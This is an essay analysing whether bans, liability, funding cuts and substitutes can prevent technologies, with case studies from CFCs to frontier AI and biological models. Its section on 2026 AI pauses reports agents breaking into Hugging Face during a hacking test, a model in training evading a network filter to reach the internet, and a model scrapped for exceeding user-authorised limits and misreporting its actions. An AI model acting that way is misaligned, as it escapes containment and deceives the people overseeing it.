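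The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best example here of a successful restriction on a profitable product. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, and their release damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Gans notes that regulation first stimulated research to make substitutes more practical, then pushed companies towards them although they were more expensive at the time. Governments therefore did not simply wait for a good substitute to appear. Something similar happened when unleaded petrol replaced leaded petrol.

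CFCs were relatively easy to replace because buyers wanted cold food and didn't care which chemical kept it cold. The restriction changed the technology but kept the capability people were paying for. Such a substitution won't work when customers want the dangerous capability itself, as when an army wants a more destructive weapon.

Governments had much less success with strong encryption and recreational drugs. In the 1990s the American government classified encryption software as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years as software spread over the internet. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and new industries grew up in Europe and the United States.

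Drug bans have lasted much longer than the encryption controls, but people still make and use drugs on a large scale. Sandberg finds that the bans drastically reduced scientific research into how drugs could be used, although research on psychedelics is now recovering. Meanwhile, criminals kept improving production and smuggling. A similar ban on another cheap technology might stop research that could make it safer while illegal suppliers keep selling it.

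### Did anyone prevent human cloning?

Human reproductive cloning has been possible in principle for roughly a generation, and most countries ban it. Someone who believes in restriction could say the bans have prevented it, though Sandberg attributes its absence to low demand. Barnett and colleagues accept that it looks like a genuine counterexample to their theory but argue it's too early to judge, because cloning would take many decades or even centuries to bring a meaningful competitive advantage.

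Their argument about timing also helps explain the low demand. An investor who wants a 10% annual return values a payment 30 years from now at about 6% of its amount. A company would therefore pay very little to develop a technology if its main rewards were decades away. Parents might pay sooner, but only if they wanted a genetic copy of someone enough to accept the risks and the disapproval.

If demand for human cloning had been strong, bans should have driven clinics to countries with weaker laws. Investors in heritable genome editing are already considering moving to such countries, which suggests that people behave differently when they expect many customers. The lack of any confirmed cloned child therefore supports Sandberg's explanation more than the idea that bans suppressed a strong market. But the bans may also have kept demand low. They discouraged clinics from advertising the service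 and scientists from making it safer, so we don't know how many people would have wanted a safe and legal version.

Cloning is therefore weak evidence for either side of the debate over whether a ban can hold back a technology that investors badly want.

### Reducing the reward

In the market test, a ban with fines mainly raises the developer's cost. Other policies reduce the income a company expects, and some of these can influence developers even in countries that never adopted them.

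One way to restrict these technologies is to ban their sale in enough countries that developing them is unprofitable. Suppose a product would earn its developer $100 million worldwide and cost $60 million to develop. If countries that account for 30% of sales ban it, the remaining $70 million still justifies the investment. If they account for half of sales, only $50 million remains, and the developer drops the product, so it doesn't appear even in countries that would have allowed it. However, if the development cost later falls to $40 million, the product becomes profitable despite the bans.

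A government can also cut off a seller's income without banning the product. A 2006 American law stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Sandberg reports that people found ways around it, but that it prevented the growth of a gambling market aimed at Americans. Finding the banks was presumably much easier than finding every website or gambler.

Substitutes reduce the reward by giving customers another way to get what they want. Suppose a dangerous product is worth 100 to a buyer and a safe one is worth 40. A seller can charge at most 60 more for the dangerous product than the safe one costs. If subsidies and research raise the value of the safe product to 90, that difference falls to 10, and a tax of 15 on the dangerous product is enough to make buyers switch. Without the better substitute, the tax would have to exceed 60, and smugglers would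 have a much stronger reason to avoid it.

A substitute can reduce demand for a technology without eliminating it. File sharing survived prosecutions around the world that the entertainment industry supported, but Sandberg thinks innovation in it slowed in recent years because people could use cheap, convenient streaming services instead. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised before it could compete with fossil fuels. It now competes on cost, although fossil fuels remain in use.

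Drago thinks harmful technologies can create markets for their own substitutes, because people will pay to avoid the harm. He calls these markets *countermarkets*. They work best when the people at risk know about the danger and can afford to avoid it. They are much less reliable when the harm would fall on future generations or on people too poor to pay. Governments may then have to fund the substitute, as they did with renewable energy.

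Social norms deter companies from some profitable choices that would damage their reputations. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of Pfizer deliberately infecting volunteers with covid in defiance of medical ethics and the regulator. Pfizer would have risked a fine, its standing among doctors, and perhaps its survival. Norms work best when people also respect the rules behind them and someone enforces those rules.

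Public disapproval is hard to target, though. After the Chernobyl disaster, many people concluded that nobody should build nuclear reactors at all, when they could have demanded better ones. Norms also vary between countries and have less influence on people who can work in secret. A criminal supplier doesn't need a good reputation with regulators, and a government that wants a weapon may not care whether anyone would buy it.

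### When liability does better than a ban

A company that must pay for any damage it causes has a reason to avoid harmful products, even if no regulator has yet identified the harm. Gans compares this liability with a tax, a ban on adoption and a ban on research. In his model of two competing technologies, each successful round of research improves a technology by *Δ*, and a harmful technology does damage of *δ*. Nobody knows at the start whether either is harmful.

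The model has two rounds. After the first, firms use whichever technologies have advanced, and their use may reveal harm. The regulator then chooses a policy before the second round of research. In the main version of the model, the damage is at least as large as the benefit of one improvement but smaller than the benefit of two:

*Δ* ≤ *δ* < 2*Δ*

Suppose each improvement is worth 10 and the damage is 15. The first version of a harmful technology then has a net value of −5, and the second has a net value of 5. A policy that stops people from using the first version but lets them develop the second would be better than one that stops both.

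Gans finds that a research ban gives the worst result, because firms can keep using the harmful first version. A ban on adoption prevents that, but it removes the reason to develop the better version. A tax equal to the known damage does at least as well as the adoption ban, because firms still have a reason to develop a version whose benefits exceed its harm. Liability does at least as well as the tax. It also makes firms consider the possible harm from the other technology, which the tax doesn't cover because nobody has yet shown it to be harmful.

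The result changes if the damage exceeds the benefit of even the improved version (*δ* > 2*Δ*). If the damage is 25, the second version still does 5 more harm than good, so there is no reason to keep the option of using it. Gans concludes that this strengthens the case for banning adoption, research or both. If the damage is less than the benefit of a single improvement, there is no case for a ban, though a government may still want to steer firms towards the less harmful technology.

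The ranking also depends on when the regulator acts. In Gans's main model, the regulator acts after firms have started using the technology and discovered the harm. The research ban's poor performance is therefore little evidence about banning research before a capability exists. Gans also considers the case where researchers can discover harm before anyone adopts the technology, which gives a reason for caution and for doing safety research first.

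Liability also works badly when the damage is larger than anyone could pay. Gans assumes that a penalty can't exceed the value the technology produced. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 but has a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,500. The expected damage is 15, so society would be better off without it. But the people responsible would pay at most 10, so their expected penalty is only 0.1, and they will probably go ahead. Compulsory insurance could increase the money available for compensation, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed much of the economy.

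The penalties may be even weaker in practice. Gans assumes that both the users and the suppliers of a technology are liable, but he notes that a court might hold only one of them responsible. His model also has only one regulator, so developers in it can't escape liability by moving to another country. He leaves international coordination for later research.

These limits make the model more useful for ordinary commercial harms than for capabilities that could kill millions of people. The model also ranks policies by their total benefits and harms, whether or not they prevent a capability. Liability often ranks above the alternatives because it lets a harmful technology improve until it is worth using, but someone who wants the technology never to exist would consider that a failure.

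### The cases nobody counts

The historical record may make restrictions look weaker than they are. A failed restriction leaves behind products, companies and sometimes famous court cases, while one that works early enough may leave only a proposal that an investor rejected in private. The inventor may never have written the idea down, especially if it clearly couldn't be sold.

To see how large this bias could be, suppose governments restricted 100 technologies that the market wanted and prevented 20 of them. Suppose also that historians notice 90% of the technologies that people developed, but only 10% of those that governments prevented. Historians would then know of 72 failures and 2 successes. Restrictions would seem to work less than 3% of the time, although they actually worked 20% of the time.

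Supporters of restrictions can make the opposite mistake if they count technologies that few people wanted, possibly including human cloning. Adding ten of these to the historians' list would raise the apparent success rate to 12 out of 84, or 14%, but none of the ten would be evidence that a ban can overcome strong demand.

The database of inventions in Asterisk relies mainly on Wikipedia and usually dates a technology from its first practical version. It can show that some inventions took much longer than others, but not how many promising ideas nobody ever made work. A larger database wouldn't solve this problem. Merton's warning about unknown researchers who failed applies here too.

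As with studies of lost research funding, researchers could get a fairer sample from old lists, such as patent applications or proposals to investors. They could estimate how much each idea might have earned, find out which ones governments restricted, and check what happened to all of them. These lists would still miss ideas that people didn't propose because of a ban.

Secret patents come close to such a sample, because American officials record each invention when they order its owner to keep it secret. Sandberg cites evidence that these orders reduced both the commercial use of the secret inventions and later inventions based on them, even after officials lifted the orders. This suggests that a restriction can keep slowing a technology after the restriction ends, even when the technology might have been profitable. It doesn't show that restrictions can prevent an invention, because the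 original inventions already existed.

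## Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI research depended on a few public funders for its first decades, and it slowed for about ten years when they cut their support in the 1970s. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and the pauses they tried in 2026 lasted only days or weeks. A few AI capabilities still depend on grants, or on data that few laboratories produce, and restricting those capabilities looks more promising than restricting the whole field.

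### When a few agencies paid for AI

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched AI as a field. In the 1960s, most American funding for AI came from the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, and went to a few institutions such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In Britain, the main funder was the Science Research Council.

The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to assess the field. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he approved of automation for specific industrial tasks and of computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the work meant to connect the two, including general-purpose robots. Programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew too quickly. The council withdrew most of its support for this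 kind of research, and only a few British universities continued it.

American researchers lost funding for a different reason. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose. DARPA turned to projects with specific military goals, and by the mid-1970s it had heavily cut its open-ended AI research. Researchers call the lean years after these cuts the first "AI winter".

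Governments that had lost interest in AI began funding it again within about a decade, in the early 1980s. They did so only after companies had started buying expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and Japan had announced an ambitious national computing project. In 1983 Britain responded with the Alvey Programme and DARPA with its Strategic Computing Initiative.

These cuts are weak evidence about what a deliberate restriction could do. The funders left because the results had disappointed them, and nobody was trying to prevent a dangerous capability. Computers were also far too slow for today's methods, so more funding might not have produced much more progress.

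The history of neural networks, the method behind current models, is more informative. Geoffrey Hinton finished his doctorate on them at Edinburgh in the 1970s, found little support in Britain and moved to the United States, then Canada. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for a small programme he led. Meanwhile, video game players were paying for the development of powerful graphics chips. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained a network on two consumer graphics cards and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their start-up the following year. One small funder was enough to sustain the research, and an unrelated market paid for the most expensive technology it depended on.

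### What investors now pay for

Frontier AI easily passes the market test today. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

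OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still a private company and doesn't publish full accounts. Most of its figures below come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
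| Computing it has agreed to pay for | more than $500 billion over a decade | around $750 billion by 2030 |

The quarterly revenue figures are from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The loss figures are from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

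OpenAI's growth may since have stalled. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). In October the company had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, according to another unnamed source in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

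The companies that own the data centres do much of the spending. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the 2026 spending plans that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft announced in October and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the total nearer $750 billion. The four spent $207 billion from July to September, up from $113 billion in the same months of 2025. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

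This investment is a bet on future income. To recover $730 billion over five years with a 10% annual return, the owners would need about $190 billion a year after running costs. Based on their latest quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue is about $108 billion, and both lose money. The comparison is rough, because the data centres also serve many other customers and the buildings last much longer than five years. The market test depends on what investors expect, so a technology can pass it for years before anyone makes a profit.

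Those expectations can change. Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they brought in during the quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after they reported their results. Three weeks later, though, investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in Anthropic, the largest stock-market flotation on record. They had become more cautious about the price but were still interested in the technology.

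### Could a few decisions stop it?

Judging by these figures, the reward seems to make prevention impossible. If Anthropic stopped, its customers would buy from OpenAI or Google, and its investors and engineers could follow them. Each remaining company would then have more to gain. Suppose six developers could each build the next generation of models, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing not to. The chance that all six hold back is less than 2%.

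The opposite reading is that frontier AI depends on a few funders, because hardly anyone outside a small group of companies can pay to develop a frontier model. These companies also depend on one another. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon, about $114.5 billion from Google and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, according to Daily Sabah. Amazon and Google are also among its largest shareholders. The chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle rely heavily on OpenAI as a customer.

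Control within a company can be even narrower. Anthropic's seven co-founders decide by majority how to cast 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, so four of them could decide such a vote.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, although Google designs its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features.

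If all six developers depend on chips made with one supplier's machines, and there is a 50% chance that the supplier stops selling those machines, there is a 50% chance that all six lose their supply of new chips. Restricting the supplier also takes far less monitoring than holding every developer to a promise.

But ASML and TSMC have no commercial reason to refuse these sales, so a government would have to force them to. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has already done this with ASML, keeping the company's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The American rules still allow Chinese companies to use the best chips remotely, though they prohibit sending the chips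 to those companies, according to LaC News24.

These controls are meant to slow a rival. Using the same suppliers to stop everyone would require the United States to give up its own lead, and President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to keep that lead. State demand therefore protects the supply chain where it would otherwise be easiest to restrict.

Cutting off new chips would also leave the existing ones running. Developers could keep improving their models on data centres that have already cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A chip restriction would slow them at first, and its effect would grow as they needed more computing power and their equipment wore out.

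Stopping has become expensive for the developers too. Anthropic's computing commitments average about $1 billion a week over the decade, and it must pay for much of that computing even if it goes unused. A pause in training wouldn't waste all of that money, because Anthropic could use the idle chips to serve customers or do safety research. But a company with these bills can't easily go a year without new products.

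The case for concentration is strong on one point, because the United States and a few allies probably could halt the growth of frontier computing if they agreed to, though nothing they did in 2026 suggests that they want to.

### How quickly others catch up

Concentration at the frontier matters less if other developers soon catch up. The clearest measure is the lag between the best closed models and the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models had trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it estimated that the lag had averaged about three months since 2023.

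A short lag limits what one company can achieve by pausing. Suppose a leader pauses for *L* months while its closest rival is *g* months behind and keeps going at the same speed. The frontier then moves again after about *g* months, so

delay ≈ the smaller of *L* and *g*

If the leading developer pauses for a year and a rival is three months behind, the pause delays the frontier by about three months. After that, the pause only makes the leader lose its position. Closed models from rival companies may be less than three months behind, which would make the delay even shorter.

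The formula is too pessimistic if the followers depend on the leader. Developers learn from one another's published methods, and they can train a model on a better model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. Followers may be quick to copy an ability that another developer has demonstrated but much slower to discover the next one. A measured lag of three months therefore doesn't show that they would have developed the ability within three months without the leader.

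Better methods also reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Two of them later helped write the essay arguing that the future of AI is already fixed. If the requirement keeps halving every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $44 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. If the halving took 16 months, it would cost about $210 million.

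Small developers may benefit less than this implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements separately. They found that the largest gains appear mainly in very large training runs, and that progress in small models had been far slower than earlier estimates suggested. If they are right, the companies with the most computing power gain most from better methods, and the cost of entry falls more slowly for everyone else.

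The cost of using a model is falling quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On one test of long professional tasks, the newer model scored 5.2% higher at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI made this comparison itself and chose which test to publicise.

These estimates weaken both readings. A few decisions could delay capabilities that no model has yet, because few developers are able to reach them first. Once a capability exists, it spreads within months or a few years, and no one can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Preventing a capability therefore requires acting before the first developer reaches it.

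### What restraint achieved in 2026

In 2026 the leading companies tried holding back for the first time on any scale. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. There were also early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both as reasons for slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

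A second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training got past a network filter and queried a chatbot on the open internet.

| Action | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | training meant to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | its largest planned training run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | several weeks |
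| OpenAI, September | reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | never released |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, is one of the main ways companies now improve their models. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) is the source for the length of the September pause.

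OpenAI used some of this time to add two separate barriers, either of which would have blocked the September breach. It also stopped giving frontier models internet access during training. But NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that in October, after training had resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

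OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to a case of prevention. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorised, or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the earlier model. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new version.

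OpenAI withheld one product, but the capability reached the public weeks later in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cyber risk and "High" for biology and chemistry. It is also the company's first public model rated "High" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Withholding the earlier product may still have been worthwhile if Astra is better at staying within its limits.

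OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than a month and covered only part of its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for much more. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

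In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is hard to test because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough. Its IPO filing lists the danger that AI-assisted research will improve its models faster than it can make them safe, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports. The founders' voting power makes the promise easier to keep if shareholders object, but it doesn't stop competitors from continuing their work.

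Governments did less. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Better audits could make a dangerous model easier to detect, but it doesn't require any company to stop building one.

Cooperation between the United States and China on AI has so far consisted mostly of agreeing to talk. The two governments set up a "super intelligence" dialogue in September (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said in November that they would exchange methods for testing models before release and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not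 say whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. If both militaries kept to that, it would limit one use of AI but not what the models can do. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

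None of these steps is known to have prevented a capability from being developed. The pauses delayed some models by days or weeks, and the diplomatic agreements had not visibly delayed anything by the end of the year. But the pauses do show that a leading company can stop training at short notice and start again without losing its place in the market. That was uncertain before, and it makes a longer, coordinated pause somewhat easier to imagine. The obstacle is persuading or forcing every serious rival to join.

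### Biological models and pathogen data

AI as a whole is incentive-driven, but some capabilities within it need separate tests. Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins. The worry is that a model trained on the right data could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

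Drug companies are obvious customers for general protein models. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, raised $142 million in 2024 to build them. Predicting what makes a human virus spread more easily or escape immunity has a much smaller market, mainly vaccine developers who want to anticipate new variants. It also requires laboratory measurements that link particular sequences to particular traits. Public grants pay for much of that work, and relatively few laboratories can do it safely. So even when a company builds the model commercially, the data behind its most dangerous ability may still depend on a few funders.

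Some developers already leave hazardous biological data out of training. The nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants when they trained Evo 2, a large model of DNA released in 2025. Evo 2 performs poorly on the excluded viruses, so the exclusion removed some ability. EvolutionaryScale removed many viral and toxin sequences from the training data for the open version of its ESM3 model.

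But both models are open, and a user with suitable data can train them further. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested this with Evo 2 and found that further training restored some of the missing ability. The recovery was modest, and on one measure the model did only a little better than chance. The result still shows that excluding data from training gives limited protection while the data remain easy to obtain.

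Exclusions are also rare. Epoch AI reviewed about 375 biological models and found in early 2025 that only about 3% had any safeguards. Many of these models come from small academic groups that lack the staff and expertise to judge which sequences are dangerous. If each developer decides for itself, the least cautious one determines what people can download.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, recommends controlling biological data through a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the safety levels that biological laboratories already use. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data from which a model could learn how to make pathogens more dangerous. Approved researchers could still use those data. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea.

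The number of people holding the data determines how well this could work. Suppose 20 laboratories hold the same kind of measurement, and each has an independent 5% chance of making it public within ten years. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If their funders required secure storage as a condition of their grants, and this cut each laboratory's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance would fall to about 10%. A few public agencies could impose that condition without waiting for a law. Private laboratories and foreign funders would need separate rules.

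Current American policy does little of this. The July 2026 rules on dangerous virus research leave purely computational work mostly unrestricted, so a scientist barred from using federal money for an experiment may still be able to train a model that predicts its result.

Researchers have several objections to restricting the data. Scientists use the same measurements to design vaccines and to recognise a dangerous variant early, so even a short wait for approval could lead to more deaths during an outbreak. Chinese scientists put the genome of the covid virus online in January 2020, and vaccine developers around the world began work within days. A rule that covered ordinary genomes would have slowed them down. The proposal tries to avoid this by concentrating on data about what makes pathogens dangerous, but someone has to decide which data those are, sometimes before anyone understands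 the results.

Scientists in poorer countries also complain that they often supply the samples that others study, but could find it hardest to meet the security requirements for access to the results. Governments have argued for years over how to share the benefits of pathogen samples, and data controls would add to that dispute. Funders could reduce the problem by paying for secure facilities that scientists anywhere can use remotely.

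Anyone can already download most known viral genomes, and a restriction on data can't remove those copies. But it can cover measurements that nobody has made yet, which would probably be more useful for training a dangerous model than sequences alone.

General-purpose models are a harder case because they learn biology from scientific papers and textbooks, but developers can filter that material too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology before training an open-weight model. The model lost little of its other ability and resisted substantial attempts to teach it the missing knowledge afterwards. However, it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the filter only works if that information is hard to find elsewhere.

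Filtering also has a commercial cost that grows as companies sell more AI to drug developers, because a customer who wants help with a vaccine may prefer a model trained on virology. AI companies can offer a fuller model only to approved laboratories, but a competitor may sell a similar one to everyone. The unpublished laboratory data are easier to protect, because they are still worth little to chatbot companies and the public agencies that fund their collection can set the terms before it begins.

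## Choosing a restriction and checking whether it works

Knowing who would pay for a technology helps estimate how much a restriction could reduce the chance that the technology is ever developed. Someone choosing between restrictions also needs to know how much harm each technology would do and what people would lose without it.

### What a restriction is worth

The value of a restriction is roughly

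Δ*p* × *H* − *B* − *E*

Here Δ*p* is the fall in the chance that the capability exists by a set date, *H* is the harm it would do, *B* is the benefit lost and *E* is the cost of enforcement. *H* should be an average over all the outcomes that might follow if the capability existed, including those in which nobody misuses it. Using the worst case instead would make almost any restriction look worthwhile.

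Suppose that persuading a few funders to stop paying for some research would cut the chance that a capability is developed from 60% to 10%, while regulating a product that many companies want to sell would cut the chance that it is developed from 95% to 90%. If each would do 100 units of harm, restricting the research prevents 50 units on average and restricting the product prevents 5. But if the product would do 2,000 units of harm, restricting it prevents 100 units, twice as much as restricting the research. The two restrictions are equally valuable when the product is ten times as harmful as the capability.

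Priorities therefore can't depend on feasibility alone. A campaigner who works only on winnable cases may ignore a much more dangerous technology that a restriction could make slightly less likely.

The choice also depends on *B* and *E*. Suppose they add up to 2 units for the research and 22 for the product, which has paying customers. Restricting the product is then the better choice only if it is more than 14 times as harmful as the research.

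The burden of enforcement is easy to underestimate because much of it falls on harmless work. Under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 on dangerous biological research, every institution that receives federal life sciences funding must set up a review committee of at least five experts and train its researchers each year. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) notes that these institutions must assess all their life sciences research, including projects nobody considers risky. If 100,000 projects each took five hours to assess, the work would occupy about 280 people for a year.

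The formula also assumes that *H* stays the same, but *H* may rise if the work moves to less careful laboratories. If a restriction cuts the chance of a capability from 60% to 50% but raises the harm from 100 units to 130, the expected harm goes up from 60 to 65.

### Adding the value of delay

A restriction may leave the chance that a technology exists by 2050 at 95% and still be worth having, because it gives people time to build a defence. Let *d* be the chance that the defence is ready first, *H*₁ the harm with the defence in place and *H*₀ the harm without it. Then

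expected harm = *p* × [*d* × *H*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *H*₀]

Suppose the technology has a 95% chance of being developed, and would do 1,000 units of harm without the defence and 200 with it. If a delay raises *d* from 20% to 60%, the expected harm falls from 798 units to 494. Without the delay, a restriction would have to cut the chance of the technology being developed to about 59% to reduce expected harm by the same amount.

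This gain disappears if nobody is building the defence, or if the restriction slows the defence as much as it slows the threat. Experts raised this kind of concern about the 2026 policy when they told Infection Control Today that it could weaken preparations for outbreaks.

A defence must also be in use before it counts as ready. In the 1960s the United States introduced locks to prevent the misuse of nuclear weapons. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them fully, and may even have set the codes to all zeros. An analyst who counted the locks as ready when engineers finished designing them would have put *d* much too high.

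### Matching the instrument to the payer

| Who pays | Instrument | How it works | Who can evade it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few funders | Funders' refusals | the work runs out of money | anyone with another source of money | American limits on stem cell funding, 2001–2009 |
| A few funders | Grant conditions | researchers must follow a rule to keep their grants | institutions that don't need the funder's money | NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976 |
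| A few funders | Journal policy | researchers get less recognition for dangerous results | authors who publish elsewhere or work in secret | review of two bird flu papers, 2012 |
| A few funders | Statutory ban | the law forbids the work, whoever pays | people who move abroad or hide the work | bans on human reproductive cloning |
| The market | Liability and compulsory insurance | developers pay for the damage they risk | firms that can't pay, or whose role nobody can prove | American insurance rules for nuclear reactors, 1957 |
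| The market | Licensing | developers need approval before they sell | sellers in countries without the rule | European rules on genetically modified organisms |
| The market | Control of inputs | suppliers refuse unapproved buyers | buyers who find a careless supplier | controls on nuclear materials |
| The market | Subsidised substitutes | customers choose something safer | customers who want the dangerous capability itself | solar power |
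| States | Treaties with verification | governments promise restraint and inspect one another | states that cheat or don't join | the Chemical Weapons Convention |

Funders can refuse to support research without waiting for a new law, as several have done with mirror life, but others remain free to fund it. A legal ban also covers companies and donors that become interested later, though it is easier to pass before they do.

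Journals have less power to restrict dangerous research than they seem to. In 2012 they published two papers on altering a deadly bird flu virus. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), a foreign government had considered one of the drafts too risky to send by post or email. A US federal advisory board first recommended withholding important details, but it changed its mind after seeing revised versions. The review delayed publication by months, and by then the scientists had already finished the experiments.

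Licensing requires developers to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a product. Sandberg finds that restrictions on genetically modified organisms in the European Union and elsewhere have strongly limited their spread and development. Companies can still sell them in countries without such restrictions, so a licence works best when the countries that require it make up a large part of the market.

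Controls on inputs depend on suppliers checking their customers. Esvelt and his team, with the FBI's approval, tested 38 companies by ordering DNA from the 1918 influenza virus under a pseudonym. He told the Senate in 2024 that 36 of them shipped it and that no law regulated such sales. The industry's trade group had asked Congress for regulation, because companies have no official way to tell which customers are legitimate. A dishonest buyer needs only one careless supplier, so a voluntary standard that most companies follow offers little protection.

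Safer substitutes need much less enforcement. Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, a module would cost about 11% of its original price. A government that pays for the early, expensive units of a safer product can help bring its price down until customers choose it themselves.

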